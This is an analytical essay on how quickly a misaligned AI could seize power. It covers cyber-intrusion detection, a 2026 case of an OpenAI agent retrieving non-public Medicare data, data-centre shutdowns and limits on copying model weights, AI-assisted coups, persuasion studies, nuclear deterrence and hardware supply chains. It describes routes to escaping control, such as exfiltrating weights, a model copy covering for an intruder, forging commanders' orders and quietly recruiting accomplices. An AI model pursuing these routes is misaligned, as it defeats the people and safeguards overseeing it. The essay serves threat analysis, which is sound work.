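If d, the chance of detection in each system, is 5%, an intruder has a 95% chance of staying hidden in one system, but only about an 8% chance of staying hidden in all of 50 systems and less than 1% in all of 100. The chances aren't really independent. One owner who finds the intruder can warn the others, which makes the AI more likely to be caught elsewhere. But if many owners rely on the same monitoring software, an AI that can evade it in one system can evade it in the others.

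Detecting an intrusion helps the defenders only if somebody acts on it. An alarm at one company helps them much more if it leads to a search of all the others within hours than if it goes unread.

### Entering a system and keeping control of it

News reports often use "hacked" for several different degrees of control. An intruder who has entered a system can read or copy some of what is on it, and one who disrupts it can stop it working. Running the system is harder, because the intruder has to make it do something useful, such as delivering electricity to chosen places or processing payments without errors. Continuing to run it after the owner finds out is hardest, because the owner usually has the machines, the building and the staff.

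Hackers who take over a computer system may not keep control of the equipment it runs. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the networks of three electricity distributors months earlier, and that day they used the distributors' own control systems to shut down dozens of substations. Engineers restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand.

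The hackers kept their access secret for months but could disrupt the supply for only a few hours, and they never gained lasting control of the grid. The distributors recovered quickly because the equipment still had manual switches and their staff knew how to use them. They could therefore restore power without first repairing their computers, and the control centres were still not fully working two months later. A more automated grid with fewer engineers would have taken longer to restore.

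AI can now do some of what those hackers did, at least in simulation. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview also beat the AI Security Institute's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. But as in Ukraine, an engineer could still operate the equipment by hand after a break-in.

An intruder can keep control of a system after being discovered if the owner can't manage without the system, or if the people who could disconnect it refuse to. The intruder might also need control only briefly. Six hours without electricity or telephones could hinder people trying to stop a seizure of power that was already under way, though it won't give anyone lasting control of a country.

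### Response times in 2026

Three cases from 2026 show how quickly institutions noticed and responded to digital attacks outside a simulation.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved data that weren't public. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI was the first to notice the breach, while reviewing its models' past activity because of a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It had recorded the breach by 12 August.

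OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours later. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's first known record of the breach dates from 54 days after it happened, and the company sent the email 29 days after that.

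The seriousness of the breach is still in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes an analysis by the news site The Record, which found that the portal may have let any visitor do some of what the agent did. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the agent had obtained login credentials, but later said publicly that the agent had retrieved some. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

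The agent was researching medical spending rather than trying to seize anything, so the case is weak evidence of how well an AI could carry out a takeover. It is better evidence of how well computer systems are guarded. The agent had little reason to hide its tracks, yet its developer took almost two months to find out what it had done, and the portal's owner learned about it only from the developer.

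The response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, was much faster. Researchers had found bugs in PHP in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) reports that another team used AI in 2026 to develop working attacks and told PHP's maintainers. The maintainers warned the public on 20 October and released fixes the next day.

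Within that day, dozens of government agencies sent out alerts, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, put temporary defences in place for some customers. Owners took hundreds of websites offline. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were already trying to use the flaws, although one security firm had not yet seen anyone succeed. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the shutdowns were a precaution and didn't mean that attackers had broken into those sites.

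*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks across four countries and entered a network linked to the American government. But Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. That is hard to judge afterwards, because the record looks much the same whether precautions prevented an attack or no attack was coming.

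In the third case, Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

| Case | Breach or attacks | Discovery | Notification | Repair |
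|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 10 September; the agency read the email on 11 September | Under way by 14 September |
| PHP flaws | Attempts by 21 October, break-ins reported by 28 October | Bugs found in 2024, working attacks developed in 2026 | Public warning on 20 October | Fixes released on 21 October for supported versions |
| AI-assisted attacks in Britain | Marked rise from September | During the autumn | NCSC report on 24 November | Left to each victim |

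The one-day gap between PHP's public warning and the fixes overstates how fast defenders can react. The people who developed the attacks wanted the flaws fixed, so they gave the maintainers time to prepare in private. An AI that found similar flaws and meant to use them would give no warning. The repair was also incomplete, because many websites still run older versions of PHP that no longer receive updates.

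The NCSC's judgement only partly supports the institutional objection. It implies that effective protections exist against most of today's attacks, but that the victims hadn't put them in place. The agency also knows mainly about attacks that somebody noticed and reported. If a few intruders are skilled enough to get past careful owners' defences, they are probably also better than average at avoiding detection.

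Even a national agency may take weeks to recognise a rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, in early November, officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in attacks that had started in September. The two statements may refer to different kinds of attack, so this is only weak evidence of a delay.

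### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Defenders can use the same AI models to look for flaws before attackers find them. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The AI Security Institute used AI models to find settings that left its own cloud systems exposed, and got the most useful results when people put more work into guiding the models.

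Software makers have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their code before they release it, and one fix can protect millions of customers. Removing a flaw also stops any attacker from using it later, so a long enough period of AI-assisted repair might leave well-maintained software much safer than it is now.

But finding a flaw is only the first step. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker doesn't need anyone's agreement and may not mind if its software breaks something. A hospital that lets an AI change its live systems has to consider the risk to patients if a change goes wrong, so it will want people to test and approve each one. In this case, approval steps that are meant to slow down a dangerous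 AI slow down the defenders.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A bank with a large technical staff could do this for its most important systems, but a small water company with twenty-year-old control software probably couldn't. The software's supplier may no longer exist to write the fix.

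AI therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders for now, especially against old or neglected systems, but it could help defenders more in the long run. A fast takeover in the next few years would happen while attackers still have the advantage. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) reports that the agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Those forecasts are about people who use AI as a tool. If the attacker were a misaligned AI, defenders would also have to consider whether they could trust their own AI. A security team might be using another copy of the same model to check its alarms, and that copy could overlook the intruder or tell the team that everything was fine. Models from a different developer, or older and less capable ones, would be safer, though they might miss more. The premise that people will have other AI systems working for them therefore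 supports the objection most when those systems differ from the attacking model.

### What switching off a data centre can achieve

An AI needs chips to run, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and their owners, power suppliers and governments all know where they are.

The people who run a data centre can stop any AI that depends on it. Engineers would normally close its programs from a keyboard. If the AI had interfered with those commands, staff could cut the power to the machines. They would have to shut down the backup power as well as the grid connection, because data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators that can keep them running for many hours. All of this could take minutes, but deciding to do it might take much longer, because people would have to agree that the danger was real.

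Cutting the power stops the AI but doesn't erase it. A model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called its weights, which remains on the disks. A copy somewhere else can carry on if there are enough chips there to run it.

Developers can protect their models by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could send them in about 13 minutes. At 100 million bits a second, it would take about 22 hours, which would give a security team far more time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit data transfers in this way.

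An escaped copy would still need hardware. It might run on a single server with eight advanced chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy but can also be rented. Cloud companies can close a customer's account, and owners of hijacked machines may notice that their chips are unusually busy, so the AI could keep losing computing power even as it gained more.

Shutting down the main data centre could set an AI back a long way even after copies had escaped. If the AI had been running on 100,000 chips and its copies had found another 800 elsewhere, switching off the data centre would remove more than 99% of its computing power. If the copies could then double their chips every month, they would need about seven months to get back to 100,000.

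Those months would matter a great deal if the AI's plan depended on large amounts of research, but less if it depended on hacking or persuading particular people. At the prices in the Zero Energy test, a few hundred chips might be enough to attack many networks at once, and each copy of the AI would be as capable as before the shutdown.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody can recall the copies. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests in 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced models overall, and the gap later narrowed. If that pattern continued, a capability that a developer can switch off today would be on thousands of other people's computers within a year.

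Shutting down a data centre also hurts its other users, which may include hospitals, shops and government offices. Its owner would lose a lot of money if the alarm turned out to be false. Binance faced a similar choice on a smaller scale when it suspended withdrawals. People are most likely to accept a shutdown once they have clear evidence of an attack, but by then the AI may have had time to copy itself. An operator could prepare by keeping AI systems on separate machines with their own power switches, so that staff could turn them off without disrupting other users.

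## Police, armies and the people who must obey

If the owner of a data centre refused to switch off a dangerous AI, a government could send the police to do it, backed by soldiers. The order would work only if the officers carried it out. Without soldiers who obey, a president is no stronger than anyone else, and each soldier obeys partly because the others do.

Relying on human police and soldiers protects a society, because people can hold back. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, but the local commanders decided not to use them, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Divided command also protects a society. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and nobody can give orders to all of them.

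Obedience can pass from one leader to another within hours. An AI wouldn't need to defeat an army whose officers already believed a new leader had taken power.

### Why coups are over so quickly

The best evidence on this comes from coups, in which soldiers or other insiders try to remove a government illegally. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled a worldwide list that they still update. They count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By that standard, 235 of the 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017 succeeded, according to Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. Albrecht and colleagues also reviewed the cases themselves, requiring ten days in power, and counted 229 successes in 477 attempts.

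A success rate of about half overstates a plotter's chances, because these lists leave out plots that the authorities broke up before an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes some of them, listing 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, and nobody can count the plots that people quietly gave up.

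Coups also happen mostly in poor countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* lists 29 coups and attempts after 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' human development ranking. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a coup would succeed in a rich democracy, where attempts are rare.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Soldiers on both sides belong to the same army and don't want to kill each other or end up on the losing side, so they back whichever side they expect the rest to back. The historian Danny Orbach reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*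 (2017) that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him their political beliefs had little to do with their decision.

A simple calculation (not Singh's own) shows how this can happen. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Backing the losing side would cost him L, perhaps his career or his life. Helping the plotters would cost him a smaller amount, d, because he dislikes them. He does better by joining the coup if

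p > 1/2 + d/(2L)

Suppose an officer dislikes the plotters but thinks ending up on the losing side is ten times as bad as helping them. He joins the coup once he thinks it has more than a 55% chance of success. An officer who likes the plotters to the same degree joins at 45%. Officers with opposite politics therefore switch sides at almost the same point, and a rumour that raises everyone's estimate from 40% to 60% could lead a whole army to join.

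Coup plotters try to look as if they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals are with them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes another tactic from Singh's book in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call a meeting of senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Each commander who stays silent makes the claim more believable to the others. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the government, because the government's supporters don't know they are the majority.

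The open phase usually lasts hours or days.

| Attempt | Result | What decided it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | Failed | The emperor ordered the army to put it down | 4 days |
| Germany, July 1944 | Failed | The radio announced that Hitler was alive | Under a day |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Failed | The plotters doubted that their troops would obey | 3 days |
| Turkey, July 2016 | Failed | The president reached the public by phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks | Under a day |
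| Niger, July 2023 | Succeeded | The army command backed the rebels to avoid a fight between soldiers | Under 2 days |

Preparation takes much longer. The German plotters had spent most of a year on a coup that collapsed in an afternoon and an evening.

Expectations don't fully explain why coups succeed or fail. Orbach points out that the Japanese rebels were doing well until the emperor intervened, and that his word was final because soldiers believed he was divine. The Turkish rebels did what Singh would have advised by taking over a major television station and announcing their victory, but they still lost. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a 1967 case from Ghana, where plotters controlled the broadcasts but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them.

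An AI would have some advantages in influencing what officers expect each other to do. It could forge a general's voice, send every officer a different message at the same moment, and perhaps cut off phone service like that which helped the Turkish president survive the 2016 coup attempt. But Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by senior insiders succeed much more often than coups from the lower ranks, and an AI has no rank. Officers who had learned to distrust recorded voices would look for a commander they knew in person, so the AI's easiest route might be to work through a human who already had authority.

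### When machines replace the soldiers

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They argue that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and that sufficiently capable AI would remove that need.

American soldiers, for example, are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so they would probably refuse to help a president carry out a coup. A military robot that followed the president's orders wouldn't refuse. In the calculation above, it has no career to lose and no opinion of the plotters, so they don't have to convince it that they will win. Davidson thinks current American law might even allow a government to build such robots, because the framers of the Constitution did not anticipate robot soldiers.

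Davidson suggests that plotters could need only 10% of an army's machines to be loyal to them if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because doing nothing when the law is unclear sounds like a sensible safety rule.

Machines could also help the new rulers stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. Strikes and resignations would matter less to rulers who could replace those workers with machines.

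According to the report, three things make such a coup more likely: AI systems that are loyal to one person, loyalties hidden from everyone else, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. A head of state could openly demand loyal machines as a matter of military discipline. The head of an AI company lacks that authority and would have to hide the loyalty in models that the army later used. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had staged a coup. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and other manufacturers to join the conspiracy. Both obstacles shrink if machines do the fighting and one or two companies supply the AI.

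Human plotters with AI help could well take over before an AI could do so alone. A president or a general starts with rank, legal authority and a budget, and can order people to install the machines. A misaligned AI would have to get the same machines installed while hiding its aims. Plotters could also succeed with AI that obeys well but is no better than people at strategy. Davidson expects AI to improve at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because it is hard to check during training whether a political plan was good.

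A coup of this kind isn't an AI takeover as long as the AI obeys the plotters, but they might be wrong to think it will. A leader who replaced human soldiers with secretly misaligned AI would have removed the people best able to stop it, and the AI could then take control by disobeying orders.

All of this assumes that armies hand over a great deal. An army that bought its robots from several makers and left ammunition and repairs to people under different commanders would keep much of the protection that human soldiers provide.

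### What armed forces have handed over so far

Armed forces have automated the search for targets much further than the decision to attack. The best-known example is Maven, which the American military started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, radar and other data, suggests targets, and passes them to units that could strike them. American forces used it to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and NATO bought a version in 2025.

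Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A smaller staff has fewer people who might object. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of exposing an illegal plan. A staff of 2,000 would almost certainly expose it, while a staff of 20 would have only about an 18% chance of doing so. Automation that shrinks the staff could therefore help plotters long before robot soldiers exist.

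People still authorise the strikes. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. One officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that they could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven instead of 30, which works out at 45 seconds per target rather than two minutes.

An AI that chose the targets might deceive an officer who had 45 seconds to check each one, for instance by labelling a friendly headquarters as an enemy one. But it would struggle to take over a country this way, because crews still load and fly the aircraft, and they would notice an order to bomb their own capital.

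Some weapons depend less on people than others. In Ukraine, some small drones can steer themselves into a target after jamming cuts their radio link, although a soldier normally picks the target first. By contrast, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Without an army of machines, an AI would need human allies. Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) argues that small groups with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning have used such allies to overcome much larger societies.

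| Commander | Own force | Local allies | How long control took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 soldiers in 1519 | Tens of thousands, many from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs | About two and a half years to capture the Aztec capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 men in 1532 | Peoples the Incas had conquered, and one side of an Inca civil war | A year from capturing the emperor to entering Cusco, and about 40 years to defeat the last Inca state |
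| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | About 1,200 men at Malacca in 1511 | Rivals of the local rulers | Five years to take three major ports, and never the interior |

Disease greatly helped the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and killed many of his men. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off the civil war. Afonso is the more useful precedent, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he won much less. He held fortified ports and used armed ships to control trade, and he failed to capture Aden in 1513.

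The analogy with the Spanish conquests fits an AI best on obedience. When Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa, the Inca state kept following his orders for months, and his subjects filled a room with gold for his ransom. An AI that controlled a leader, or could convincingly issue orders in a leader's name, might exploit a modern chain of command in the same way. The Tlaxcalans are also a warning, because they saw the Spanish as a useful weapon against an old enemy, and a political faction or government might see an AI the same way.

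The comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs fits badly in other respects. The Aztecs knew nothing about Europe and had never seen a horse, but people have been writing about hostile AI for decades. An AI could also be switched off, and a modern government would have other AI systems to advise it, whereas the Aztecs had no Spanish advisers. The famous conquests are also the ones that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived.

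*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish who conquered the Aztecs. A country fits this comparison better than an AI does, since it has soldiers, ships and somewhere to retreat to, as the Spanish did.

The Spanish conquest took years even with epidemics and tens of thousands of allies, but the Spanish could send messages only as fast as a horse or a ship could carry them. An AI could contact every possible ally on the same day, though those allies would still need time to decide whether to trust it.

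### Whether an AI could win people over

Timothy B. Lee and Fodor both doubt that an AI could win people's loyalty. Fodor argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler attracted followers largely through their presence, speeches and record of success, and that bribes and threats are a weak substitute. An AI communicating by text or video has no such presence. If it hires a human front man, it depends on him to keep followers loyal.

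One reader answered that many people in history have ruled from behind a throne, and that only some of them lost power when the official ruler stopped listening. The reader also expected AI to learn social skills from talking to millions of people.

In three experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well 19 AI models could change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. The most persuasive set-up moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, roughly 40% of the effect remained among people who had talked to one of the ordinary models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, but including more factual claims made them much more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less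 accurate.

Effects on voters in a real election can be smaller. In a *Nature* paper from the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were about 10 points in tests of 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

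Davidson also told Filan about an experiment with AI on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. As he remembered it, the AI was more persuasive than nearly all the human contributors. The forum bans AI that pretends to be human, and Filan understood that the University of Zurich researchers behind the experiment would not publish it.

Even a 26-point shift on a scale doesn't show that an AI can get people to commit treason, which the experiments didn't test. Participants answered questions after a short conversation and risked nothing by changing their minds. Somebody who lets an intruder into a power station has to act, keep the secret and live with the risk of prison, perhaps for months, while colleagues and family influence them against it.

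A few people have gone much further under a chatbot's influence. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot that encouraged him. Police arrested him before he reached the Queen. The case shows that a chatbot can strengthen someone's resolve to commit a crime, but Chail was not the kind of accomplice who could run a secret operation.

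An AI could look for the few people willing to help, though, rather than persuade typical people. If one person in 100,000 were willing and the AI talked to 10 million, it would find 100 accomplices. But if one in 1,000 reported the approach, the police would receive 10,000 reports. The AI could reduce that number by getting to know people gradually and revealing its purpose only to the most promising. Intelligence services recruit spies this way, which is one reason recruitment takes them so long.

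An AI could also trick people into helping instead of recruiting them. Before the Binance theft of October 2026, an engineer believed he was applying for a job when he ran the attackers' coding test. A construction firm will put up a building for any client who pays. Much of the preparation for a takeover could rely on people who don't know what they are helping with, so Fodor's doubts about loyalty matter most at the end, when soldiers have to decide whether to point their guns at their own government.

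### What rival states add

Anyone who gained control of one country's forces would still face the forces of other countries, several of which have nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. As long as a country has this, even an opponent with far better AI runs an enormous risk by threatening the country's territory or government.

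An attacker could try to remove the threat of retaliation by destroying all the weapons at once, cutting the communications that leaders use to order a launch, or building missile defences good enough to stop the weapons that are launched. Submarines make it especially hard to destroy all the weapons. Radar hardly works through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only about a 60% chance of destroying them all, if the chances were independent.

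Launchers that travel by road are easier to find, and AI is good at searching satellite images for them. The defender can counter this cheaply with netting, decoys and faster vehicles. Hacking the launch communications may be the most plausible approach, especially since AI has quickly improved at breaking into networks. But nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so a leader would have to risk the country on an AI's assurance that the plan would work.

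Winter-Levy accepts that very fast AI progress could create a dangerous period before the other side adapted. Rivals would notice a country covering the ocean floor with sensors, but they might not notice one using AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected. They could then go on trusting submarines that had become easier to find.

Nuclear deterrence works less well against a misaligned AI than against a government. A nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories, so an AI that still needed them would have a reason to avoid one. But other countries couldn't threaten the AI without also threatening the people who lived near its computers. An AI that took over one country from the inside might also not attack any others, which would leave foreign governments with no obvious moment to act. Nuclear weapons therefore protect the rest of the world better than the society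 where the takeover begins.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their threats earlier, while an AI project is still under way. They expect any country that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence to face sabotage by its rivals, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the training or make chips fail more often.
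3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power station.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centres are hard to defend against attack. Current defences can't protect one above ground from a hypersonic missile. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it could still be sabotaged during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists and that both sides only need to recognise it.

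That seems too confident. Sabotage depends on rivals learning about a dangerous project in time, and better software can make an AI far more capable without any change visible to satellites. If a year's progress took five weeks, spies might report on a model that its developer had already replaced. Governments have also hesitated to carry out this kind of attack. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

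They might also have to decide very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would have happened if the past century had passed ten times as fast. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. A government that suspected a rival's AI was about to escape control could have equally little time to decide whether to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

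## Robots, power plants and chip factories

If a country's police and army obeyed an AI, the AI would still need somebody to keep its computers running. Chips need electricity and cooling, power stations need fuel, and the equipment eventually breaks down. People do almost all of the supply and repair work today.

### What keeps an AI running

An AI's chips sit in servers, the computers that fill a data centre. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so pumps and fans must run constantly, and servers shut themselves down within minutes if the cooling fails. The electricity comes from power stations through transformers, which change its voltage. Many of those power stations need a steady supply of gas or coal. Technicians replace failed parts at every stage, and the parts come by lorry and ship from factories all over the world.

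When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of them. Software restarted the training with little human help in almost every case, but it couldn't replace broken parts. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the site would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate and without replacements, half the chips would still work after seven years.

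An AI that lost its human workers would run out of electricity long before it ran out of chips. Backup generators at a data centre usually have enough diesel for a day or two. Software makes most of the small adjustments that keep a power grid stable, but people deal with storms, broken equipment and fuel deliveries. A copy of the AI on a few servers with their own solar panels and batteries might last for years, but it couldn't grow.

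To grow, an AI needs new chips, and few products have a more complicated supply chain. Much of the purest quartz used in chipmaking comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane closed those mines for about two weeks in 2024. ASML's machines for printing circuits onto chips come from the Netherlands, and most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. A batch of advanced chips takes about three months to process even when nothing goes wrong.

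### How long new equipment takes to build

The table gives typical times for the main kinds of equipment. The times for robot factories come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and the others are based on projects and orders up to 2025.

| Equipment | Time to build or obtain |
|---|---|
| Chip factory | About 2 years on average worldwide between 1990 and 2020; about 3.5 years for the Taiwanese company TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona |
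| Large solar farm | About a year, plus permits and a grid connection |
| Large gas power station | 2 to 3 years, after a wait of up to 7 years for the turbine |
| Nuclear power station | Often 5 to 10 years; about 11 years for the latest American reactor |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years from order to delivery |
| Robot factory | 6 to 9 months at best in China; 2 years or more in most Western countries |

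Some of these delays are mostly time spent in a queue. The few factories that make large transformers have years of orders waiting, so a government that put its own order first would get one much sooner. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, using an existing factory building and mobile gas turbines. This was possible only because other companies had already made the chips and turbines.

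Converting an old factory can also save time. Denain and Rivière found that an American car plant can change over to a new product in 6 to 10 months. An AI that gave orders through a government could presumably shorten many of these waits, but it would still have to wait months.

### Lee's case for guarding the physical world

Timothy B. Lee's main objection to a fast takeover in his 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, was this dependence on people and equipment. He found an intelligence explosion entirely plausible, but pointed out that a rogue AI would start without workers, infrastructure or natural resources.

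Lee compared such an AI to Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that an atomic bomb was possible. Szilard couldn't build one alone, so he had to interest the American government, which then set up the Manhattan Project. When the bomb was ready, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI with an idea for a new weapon would need similar help and might also lose control of the result.

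Lee also imagined sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years to live near a Neanderthal tribe. The expert would probably starve or be killed by the tribe before finishing a gun, because making one takes mines, metalworking and tools that other specialists supply. In Lee's view, people became powerful by forming large societies of specialists, and intelligence mattered mainly because it made those societies possible.

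Lee therefore wanted people to keep firm control of the physical world, a position he called "physicalism". Operators would disconnect the computers that run power plants and pipelines from the internet and keep human staff on site. Armies would keep people in charge of drones, and governments would think carefully before allowing large numbers of self-driving cars or humanoid robots. He expected any AI takeover to take decades, which would give people plenty of time to change course.

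His advice is sensible even for someone who expects no takeover, since it also protects against criminals and foreign governments. But he probably underestimated hacking. He thought cyberattacks on physical equipment would remain a nuisance even if AI made them 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, which would multiply the total damage by a thousand. One of his examples, a 2021 attack on an American fuel company, closed a major pipeline for several days.

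His estimate of decades also depends on the AI having to replace human workers with robots. Szilard's bomb took six years because nobody had built one before, but Truman gained control of it in an afternoon, when he became president. An AI could similarly gain control of things people had already built and were still running.

### Why killing everyone would doom an AI today

In 2022, Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that an AI that killed everyone now would also destroy itself, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or replace the AI's chips, which he expected to last five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new chips exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it from other engineers.

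A sufficiently clever AI might work out how to do all this alone, but Heninger argued that it couldn't be sure without trying, and that an AI with long-term goals would be risking everything on untested skills. If it practised first, people would notice, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than intentions are. It could also force or persuade experts to help, but it would need a great many people around the world to cooperate.

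One reader objected that Heninger hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed ways to make it easier. For example, an AI that had stockpiled warehouses full of spare chips and had a few hundred working robots could spend years learning how to make new ones. Heninger's conclusion still holds today, because those robots don't exist, but an AI might be able to survive alone before it had mastered the whole supply chain.

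In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

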